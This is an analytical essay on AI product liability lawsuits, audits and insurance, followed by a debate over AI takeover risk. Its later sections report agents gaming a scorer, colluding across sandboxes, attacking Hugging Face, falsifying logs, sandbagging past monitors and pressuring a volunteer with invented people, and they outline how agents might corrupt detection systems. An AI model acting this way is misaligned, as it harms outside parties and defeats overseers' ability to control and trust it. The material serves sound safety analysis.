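The federal ruling on defective products came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the company let him form a harmful attachment to its chatbots and didn't respond adequately when he mentioned self-harm. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's allegations concerned specific design features, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

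At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would justify a claim, so nobody found that Character.AI caused the boy's death. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, 2026), but the terms weren't available. The parties still had to draft the formal documents (Los Angeles Times, *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*, 2026). The settlement resolved five families' cases without a verdict that other courts could follow.

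In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him information about methods, and that OpenAI's own software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Both figures could be accurate, in which case a court would have to decide whether a well-designed product would have done more than repeat that advice.

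*Raine* is one of twelve cases that a California court has coordinated under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The title doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in its filings. If it is a product, the families have an easier task, because California law lets them argue that the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Once they show that the design caused the injury, OpenAI has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

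The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful death claims among the eight cases in the original request for coordination. Three of those who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48, so laws that protect only minors would not have covered them.

### How far a duty of care should extend

A negligence claim fails unless the company owed the injured person a duty of care. Companies owe users some care in how they design a product. It is less clear whether a chatbot company must also stop users from harming themselves or others. American courts have traditionally held people responsible for their own suicides and crimes, with exceptions for special relationships. In *Tarasoff* (1976), for example, California's Supreme Court held that therapists may have to protect someone a patient threatens.

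Supporters of a wider duty argue that OpenAI already scans conversations for danger, and that a user may not have mentioned a plan anywhere else. But a company that had to act on every flag would contact relatives or the police about huge numbers of people who were fine. A duty that applied only to dangers the company knew about would also give it a reason to stop scanning.

Some claimants base their claims on promises the company has made. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for "negligent undertaking", which applies when someone volunteers to protect others and does it carelessly. Such a claim is fair if parents relied on an alert that never came. But if courts applied the rule too broadly, a company that offered alerts would face more liability than one that offered none.

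A company's duty should be strictest for its chatbot's own answers, because it controls those and can correct them without contacting anyone. When a user needs rescuing, the company should be judged on whether it took reasonable steps, such as showing a helpline, rather than on whether it succeeded. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, a federal law that would define AI systems as products, but courts would still have to decide what a reasonable design is.

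### Speech, other people's content and misuse

Character.AI argued in *Garcia* that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive what its chatbots write. The judge accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, but she wasn't prepared to hold that the output was protected speech. Higher courts may disagree. A free speech defense is stronger against claims about ideas a chatbot expressed than against claims about missing parental controls.

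Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for content that other people provide. This defence suits chatbots poorly because they compose their own sentences, and National Law Review considers it highly unlikely to succeed. The defence might work better when ChatGPT quotes a web page it has found.

OpenAI's main defence in *Raine* attributes the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*). But manufacturers generally have to allow for misuse they can foresee. OpenAI would struggle to call suicidal users unforeseeable after October 2025, when it published an estimate of how many there were. Adam died that April, so the families need earlier evidence of what the company knew. The defence also gives companies an unfortunate reason not to publish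 such estimates.

OpenAI makes a related argument about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT enabled the attack and failed to recognise the threat. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reported in October that OpenAI had asked a federal court to dismiss three suits, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information. The argument about factual information is persuasive for facts in any library book, but weaker if, as the widow alleges, ChatGPT also discussed what would make a shooting attract more attention. On 25 November, after the claimants had amended their suits, OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

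### The states' suits

A state that sues over deceptive marketing doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it often gave false or dangerous information. It also alleges that OpenAI was negligent and collected young children's data without parental consent, and it seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

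Florida's test for an unfair practice resembles Hand's. The injury must be substantial, consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. OpenAI can therefore point to the people ChatGPT helps. Some of Florida's evidence is also weak. For example, the complaint presents the 45% figure from the EBU and BBC study as an error rate, which is a common misreading.

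The marketing claim is stronger. Florida cites advertisements that present ChatGPT as able to help run a 2,000-acre farm or manage a user's healthcare, and alleges that the advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. ChatGPT does display a notice that it can make mistakes. Such notices helped OpenAI in 2025, when a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false accusation of embezzlement. But in that case the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. A small notice may help OpenAI less when a user asked about their health because an advertisement suggested it.

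Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. It alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 such accounts, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. It would be far higher if the court counted every conversation.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October, also alleging false claims of safety and improper use of children's data. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The suits therefore shouldn't count as eight independent investigations reaching the same result. Iowa added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and Arkansas wants a court to restrict advanced AI testing until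 more safeguards are in place (TheWrap).

According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), OpenAI replied that ChatGPT already has protections for children and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. That average doesn't rule out serious harm to a few heavy users. The company also said it wanted policies that apply to the whole industry. This is a fair point about lawsuits, because the safety measures Meta accepted when it settled claims by nearly every state for $18 billion in August didn't bind its competitors.

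By early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths in these cases. The rulings so far mostly concern procedure. In April, a federal judge allowed a suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother, to continue alongside a state case about her death (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). But courts can order precautions long before a verdict. The same month, a San Francisco judge kept an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over his chat logs (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). OpenAI had suspended the account only the day before his alleged victim sued.

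### What an audit can establish

An audit can find a missing precaution before anyone has to sue. An auditor who sees only documents, such as policies and incident records, has to rely on what the company wrote down. An auditor with more access can also interview staff, rerun safety tests, attack the product and examine samples of real conversations. Access to the model's weights and to versions without filters allows deeper tests.

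Many audits check that a process exists. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, a company can have its management system certified. The auditor checks that somebody is responsible for risks, that staff assess them and that the company corrects faults. A company could pass and still sell a chatbot that gives children dangerous dosing advice. OpenAI followed its release process in April 2025 and still released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Someone has to test the product itself to learn whether it is safe, as Common Sense Media did with ChatGPT for Teens.

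A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, who may soften a report to keep the client. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. Judging a chatbot is harder than measuring smoke, but the vaguer standards for chatbots should make it more important to pay auditors independently.

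Legislators have considered outside checks on AI in Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and give certified developers some protection against injury lawsuits. That protection could attract companies that would resist a compulsory audit, but certifiers might compete for clients by being lenient. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them.

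How much an audit law achieves depends on details such as who decides whether it applies. New York City has required bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023, but lets employers judge whether their tools qualify. When researchers checked 391 employers, they found only 18 published audits. For SB 315 and the child-safety audits in Adam's Law, the main detail is whether the auditor must test the product or only check whether the company followed its own written plan.

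### What insurers cover and exclude

A business that uses a chatbot may already have cover without knowing it, because older policies for injury, professional mistakes or cyberattacks often don't mention AI. Insurers are now addressing AI explicitly. Since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for much of the American industry, has let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian startup, launched a policy through the Lloyd's market that can pay when a chatbot performs worse than it did at the start, but not when it has performed poorly all along.

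Insurers are wary partly because many customers use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year and will almost never see more than 150. If instead a single fault in a shared model would cause all the claims, each year there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 10,000. The average cost is $100 million a year either way, but in the second case the insurer needs to have $10 billion available to pay the claims.

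Model developers need even larger policies. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Cover of $300 million would equal a sixtieth of Meta's settlement.

Insurance prices could still be informative for common harms. If an insurer charges $80,000 to cover a medical chatbot and $50,000 for the same chatbot with a pharmacist check, the company has a $30,000 reason to add the check, and rivals learn that an insurer thinks it works. The insurer needs enough past claims to set these prices. A premium reflects only what the insurer expects to pay, so if courts decided that ChatGPT isn't a product, premiums might fall even though nobody was safer. Harm above the policy's limit doesn't affect the price, so a cheap policy isn't evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely.

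### Rules beforehand or liability afterwards

The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better than rules when companies know more than regulators about the risks and precautions, but that rules work better when a company couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

By these criteria, liability works well for harms that are fairly common, large enough to sue over and possible to trace, such as a wrong answer about a prescription. Courts see many such cases, and companies can adjust after the early ones. Individual lawsuits are useless for frequent harms of a few dollars each. A simple rule, such as requiring a correct link to the state's election office beside voting advice, is cheaper, and states can sue companies that ignore it.

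Rare, irreversible harms call for rules set in advance. If a chatbot helped someone cause an epidemic, the damages could exceed the developer's assets many times over, and no payment could undo the deaths. A legislature can require tests and safeguards before release, and it can require insurance so that at least some money is available. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed strengthening liability instead, by letting courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. This would make companies pay for some risks that a later judgment could never cover. But courts could award these damages only after a smaller accident, and a developer's first serious failure might be the catastrophe itself.

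A company that follows every rule may still have left out a precaution that would cost less than the harm it would prevent. Complete immunity for certified products would remove the company's reason to look for such precautions, but fewer companies would seek certification if courts ignored it. It is better to let a company present its compliance as evidence of reasonable care, and let the injured person respond that it left out a worthwhile precaution, such as a pharmacist check that would have cost $2 million and prevented $3 million of harm.

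## Whether warnings of an AI takeover are warranted

In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain lasting power over human affairs against human wishes, and courts and insurers could do nothing afterward. Some of the scientists who founded modern AI research think this could happen within years, while others dismiss the idea as science fiction. They have argued about it since ChatGPT and Bard were new, with very little evidence until the summer of 2026, when the misbehavior of AI agents provided some.

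### What counts as a takeover

Suppose a city lets an AI agent run its electricity grid. If a criminal gets the agent to cut the power, that is misuse. If the agent misreads a sensor and causes a blackout, that is an accident. If the city hands over more decisions each year, without anyone objecting, until no engineer remembers how to run the grid, people have gradually surrendered control. If officials tried to take back control and AI systems permanently stopped them, and the same happened across far more of human life than one grid, that would be a takeover.

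These routes can combine. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues point out that AI systems may not need to plot to gain influence if people freely give it to them. A takeover also needn't kill anyone. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people might live in comfort but never regain a say over their future. They add that evidence for one step towards catastrophe doesn't automatically support the whole path.

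### What the warnings of 2023 claimed

In an open letter in March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the best model behind ChatGPT. In May the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the BBC that, as far as he could tell, chatbots weren't yet more intelligent than people but soon might be. Later that month he, OpenAI's Sam Altman and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

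None of these warnings depended on ChatGPT or Bard being able to take over, so Bard's errors about simple facts didn't refute them. In October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote that existing systems had limited autonomy. They were worried about future systems that could plan, act in the world and pursue goals, which they thought might outperform people in many critical fields within that decade or the next.

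According to Fortune (2026), Hinton spoke in 2023 mostly about bad actors and loss of control, but by 2025 he was also predicting mass unemployment, which he blamed on the economic system rather than the technology. Whether he is right about unemployment does not affect the argument about takeover.

### The argument for taking a takeover seriously

The argument starts from the expectation that AI systems will pursue goals over long stretches of time. A goal in this sense needs no feelings behind it. A system has one if it keeps choosing actions that lead towards some result and tries another route when the first is blocked. Developers build such systems because an agent that can finish a week's project is worth more than one that answers a question. In 2023 the best models could complete only tasks lasting seconds. They now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days,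 according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

Training may give a system goals that nobody intended. Developers reward results, and training strengthens whatever produced them. A coding agent rewarded when its program passes a set of tests might learn to write good programs, or it might learn to make the tests pass by any means, and the two habits look the same until somebody checks closely. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare this with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar because it supplied energy. Humans then invented sweeteners that supply almost none.

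Whatever goal an AI system has, keeping power and avoiding correction will usually help it achieve that goal. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*. Suppose an agent can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten outcomes, there is a nine in ten chance that staying on serves it best. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind in 2021. But they assumed that agents choose perfectly and that goals are spread fairly evenly over the possibilities, whereas developers choose what to train for and can reward an agent for accepting shutdown. The result is a reason to worry about what happens if training goes wrong, but it doesn't show how often training will go wrong.

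Those who warn of a takeover also argue that a sufficiently capable system could succeed in gaining power. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues suggest that it might win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself to other computers. Many such systems could also run at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Hinton often says that he knows few cases of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and that the best example he can find is a baby controlling its mother.

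Finally, people may notice too late that a model has an unwanted goal. Models can already recognise some tests, and a model with such a goal would benefit from behaving well until the testing was over. Competition makes this worse, because a company or army that checks every AI decision may lose to one that doesn't.

Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is nearly certain if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost everything. They think this partly because developers would get no second attempt, since nobody would be able to correct a failure at that level. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make failure nearly certain. Developers can learn from weaker systems first, though it's unclear how well those lessons would carry over. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues make a much weaker claim, that people may irreversibly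 lose control if they aren't careful enough.

### The case against

The fullest reply is "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They still consider AI important. Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they place it in the same family as electricity, the car and the internet.

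Narayanan and Kapoor's main point is that intelligence isn't power. Power depends on money, legal authority and access to machines, which people can withhold from even a brilliant system. Organisations also adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A city would want to see an agent do smaller jobs reliably before letting it run the power grid, and an agent that followed instructions in absurd ways would fail at those jobs. According to 4o4-ai's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's risks arise when people deploy it rather than when developers build it, which gives companies and governments many chances to step in. They would rely on audits, monitoring and limited permissions, so that an agent could be safe to use even if its goals were bad. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, notes that they consider the usual idea of superintelligence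 incoherent and expect human jobs to consist more and more of controlling AI.

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, called the fear of a takeover "preposterously ridiculous" when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, as AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) records. He has argued that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, not because they are intelligent, and that engineers needn't build the same urge into machines. This addresses the fear of machines that want power, as in films, but instrumental convergence doesn't require any urge to dominate. LeCun's doubt that language models can ever lead to human-level intelligence is a better reply, because if he is right, the systems described in the takeover argument may be a long way off.

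Other critics objected that the warnings were speculative. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's social effects, called much of the talk "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". In *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*, a June 2023 commentary for the Washington think tank ITIF, David Moschella divided the fears about AI into twelve and argued that people could manage each one over time. He wrote that AI that turns against humans "remains the stuff of science fiction". The charge of speculation was fair in 2023, since hardly anybody had seen an AI system do what the warnings described. Splitting up the problem works well for deepfakes or biased software, which people can correct as they go, but less well for an outcome that nobody could reverse.

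Another objection is that the warnings serve companies, because a developer that calls its product a possible threat to civilisation is also advertising how powerful it is. In CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, James Lewis compares the fears with the witchcraft panics of the seventeenth century and mentions speculation that leading companies want regulation to hold back their competitors. Such motives could explain why Altman signed the statement, but they are a poor explanation for Hinton's warnings, because he left a senior job at Google to speak. Companies also have interests on the other side. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that after the break-in at Hugging Face, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to promote open AI tools, and trade groups have spent much of 2026 opposing state rules. These interests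 are a good reason to check the claims made on either side, but they don't show that the claims are false.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that supports the warnings, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough even if AI lacks good goals. Both sides expect AI to matter a great deal and want people to stay in charge of it. They disagree about why AI agents misbehave, whether intelligence brings power, whether oversight can keep up and how fast AI will improve.

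### Seven hundred agents and a flawed test

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began experiments in which tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, worked on hacking exercises. Some exercises were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, and some found a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

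METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the software scored the test. They already had a way to produce correct answers, which they had found within four hours, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators. But their written reasoning shows that they wrongly assumed the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, so they tried to learn enough about it to fool it.

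One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments. Some agents ended their own runs early, at the risk of failing, to gather information for the others. Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all small in scale.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and suffered no major damage, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. OpenAI's alarm didn't go off until 19 July, after other agents had gained administrator access to some of its computers.

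Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar conduct on a smaller scale. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

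Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates aren't reliable because most of the actions came from a single line of activity, and some agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed open internet access. It can't yet tell how far the agents, in their reasoning, treated the people they contacted as real.

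It is hard to believe that these incidents were stunts to show off the companies' products, as some commentators wondered, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A government body disclosed one of them as its own mistake, and outside investigators read more than a thousand transcripts of the other.

### Bad tests or bad goals

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar calls the affair a systems problem more than a problem with the models' goals. This view has considerable merit. OpenAI gave agents tasks that nobody could solve and failed to isolate the agents properly. AISI wrongly implied in some of its instructions that the exercise couldn't be solved within its limits, and agents were never told to leave outsiders alone.

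But bad tests don't explain all of the misbehaviour. In some of AISI's runs, agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task. A badly designed exam can tempt students to cheat, but most of them wouldn't break into another company's computers to learn how the examiner marks. Greenblatt also notes that OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so the problem wasn't confined to one set of exercises.

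These incidents support the claim that training can produce unintended goals, in this case a high score by almost any means. They also partly support instrumental convergence, since the agents gathered resources, cooperated and hid evidence when their goal was only a test result. But there is no sign that the agents sought lasting power. Agents that stop their own runs to help a group aren't protecting themselves, and Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Only a small share of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents took part, although many of the others may never have found the message board.

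METR's findings have limits. The investigators had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details, though METR says no removal affected its conclusions except in the cases it flags.

People who accept these facts still disagree about how alarming they are. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's rogue agents are a normal accident* compares the affair with the Morris worm, a student's experiment that infected a tenth of the internet's computers in 1988 and led to better security. On this view, society should almost welcome such incidents. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the affair felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She expects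 that by about the end of February 2027, agents will be able to keep a hidden and lasting presence inside an AI company.

Her forecast is useful because people will soon be able to check it, but the 50% isn't a measurement. The remaining half is presumably harder, since it includes defeating every government. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, rated that summer's incidents Level 2 on its five-level scale for loss of control (*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, 2026; scale explained in IST's *Q&A*). That rating looks about right, although IST published it three weeks before METR revealed how many agents had cooperated.

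### Whether intelligence brings power

People stopped the agents in both cases by ordinary means, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. In one case Hugging Face's security staff locked the agents out, and in the other a volunteer read some code and didn't trust it. However, AISI adds that agents were only narrowly stopped in several cases, and that this depended on somebody being alert rather than on a barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

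The incidents fit less well with the claim that risks arise only when people deploy AI. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal OpenAI model, and the harm came from a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that giving an agent internet access is a form of deployment. But then mainly a few developers can step in, and customers and regulators may hear about a problem only afterwards.

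A takeover would require much more than breaking into computers. Readers of Cotra's post asked how agents could defeat humanity, and one doubted that most of the possible means, such as robots or biological weapons, would be available within six months. In Cotra's scenario, the agents need none of these at first. Hidden inside an AI company, they would corrupt the systems meant to detect them and influence later models, while the company gave them more of its work. They could seize physical power only once governments and armies depended on them.

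This path is coherent, but it requires people to keep handing over authority for a long time without finding out. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that even superhuman systems might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. For now, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument. Their case weakens as institutions let AI agents check other agents, because institutions can restrain only the agents they can inspect themselves.

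### Whether oversight keeps pace

AISI shut down its tests within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the misconduct had begun three days earlier. AISI found it through general network monitoring because it had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked. It had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and, by its own account, didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI took almost a week longer than Hugging Face to respond to its own agents.

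These failures came from a lack of effort as much as a lack of knowledge, and institutions can learn from them. AISI is adding live monitoring and stricter limits on internet access, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend. Investigators could also read the agents' chains of thought, an advantage few people expected in 2023.

That advantage may not last. Chan and colleagues write that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee, and OpenAI's monitors have already failed to catch GPT-6 Astra underperforming when testers told it to. METR's reliance on AI to read the transcripts is also a warning, because people who can investigate a swarm of agents only with the help of similar agents need to know that those helpers are honest. Oversight usually lagged behind AI systems in 2026, although nothing terrible happened.

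### How fast AI could improve

Slow progress would give people time to fix these problems. Chan and colleagues examine the opposite case, an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of advances take months or less. Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic all worked on the paper.

The central quantity in their analysis, *r*, compares the gain in research labour from better AI with the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Each software advance makes the next come sooner if *r* is above 1, while progress slows down if it is below 1. Data on past AI research give an average *r* of about 1.39. The first row below is the paper's own calculation, and the others apply the same formula to lower values. All three rows assume that AI already does all AI research and that the first doubling of software quality takes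 4.5 months.

| Value of *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | Takes 24% less time | About 17 months |
| 1 | Takes the same time | About 40 months |
| 0.8 | Takes 15% more time | About 75 months |

In the first row, software ends up improving more than ten times as fast as it does today. But the data don't establish which row is right. The estimates cover three areas of research, and in two of them the 90% range extends below 1. They also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, which may have made software progress look easier than it was. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses.

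Another obstacle, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), is that growth can run away towards infinity only if the time between one generation of AI and the next rapidly approaches zero. In the first row, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, whereas a large training run can take three months or more. Developers could improve a model between these runs, but nobody knows how much progress that would allow.

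AI is doing more of the work of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the trend is more informative than the exact share. Forecasts based on such trends are still unstable. The AI Futures Project, which had earlier pushed its predictions back, titled its November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). An intelligence explosion is plausible enough to prepare for, but the evidence is not yet sufficient to expect one in a particular year.

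### What the experts' probabilities are worth

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers in October 2023 and received 2,778 replies. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Other respondents estimated the chance of this happening specifically because humans couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so either the wording affected the answers or the two groups differed. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worry about the subject may have been more willing to reply.

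Skilled forecasters give lower estimates than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on short-range questions, put it at 0.38%. That record gives the superforecasters' estimate some weight, but they underestimated how fast AI would progress. An AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, while the median superforecaster had predicted 2035 and the median AI expert 2030.

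Many AI researchers also haven't thought much about this argument. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning about the argument may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about it.

The estimates differ so much partly because disagreements about each step compound when the probabilities are multiplied. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 50% a step the result is 3%, and at 20% it is 0.03%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied six such estimates in 2021 and got about 5% by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. Multiplying can also mislead, because one chain of steps leaves out other routes to the same outcome, and splitting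 an argument into more steps tends to lower the result.

Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher, long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely. In September 2026 he said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His change of mind deserves more weight than a repeated warning from someone who has always been alarmed, but it is still one person's judgment.

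These surveys show that many people who know the technology regard a takeover as a real possibility, but their numbers are not measured failure rates and should not be used that way in a risk calculation. The incidents of 2026 also make parts of the argument look more plausible than they did in 2023. This evidence is enough to justify warning that people could lose control of future AI systems, but not the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, because the later steps, in which agents gain lasting power and defeat every attempt to stop them, remain untested.

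### Claims from 2023 that have aged badly

Those who issued the warnings got some things wrong. The open letter treated GPT-4 as the stopping point, yet companies have since trained many stronger models without a catastrophe. This suggests that the letter set the limit too low, though it doesn't refute a warning about superhuman systems. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote that unforeseen abilities emerge spontaneously as models grow. Earlier that year, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that some apparent leaps in ability came from tests that gave no credit for partly correct answers. The October paper also described AI decision-making as opaque and said that researchers could test large models only by trial and error. Researchers can now learn a good deal from a model's written reasoning, even if they can't fully trust it.

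In March 2023 LeCun, a critic of such warnings, argued that models which write one token at a time are doomed because errors accumulate. If each token has a chance *e* of going wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*. With an error rate of one in 1,000, fewer than one in 20,000 answers of 10,000 tokens would be entirely right. Chan and colleagues cite research tests in which models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, often with useful results. The formula applies only if a model can never recover from a mistake, but models frequently go back and correct their own work.

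In 2023, Myers West described chatbots as "akin to applied statistics", without any capacity for deeper understanding. That may still be defensible as philosophy, but it was a poor guide to what such systems would soon be able to do. ITIF's prediction that machines wouldn't surpass general human intelligence for a very long time could still prove correct. But Moschella also promised "plenty of time to gauge the best path forward", and three years later OpenAI took almost a week to notice what 700 of its own agents had done.

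## Which precautions the takeover warnings justify

People who disagree about how likely an AI takeover is can still agree on many precautions, because one that requires little money or effort can be worth taking even if a takeover is very unlikely.

### How likely a takeover would have to be

Suppose a takeover would cost humanity as much as 1,000 years of AI's benefits, and a safety measure costs 1% of one year's benefits and cuts the danger by a tenth. (All these figures are invented.) If the chance of a takeover is *p*, the measure pays off when

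0.1 × *p* × 1,000 > 0.01, so *p* > 0.01%.

A year's halt to AI that also cut the danger by a tenth would cost a whole year's benefits. It pays off when

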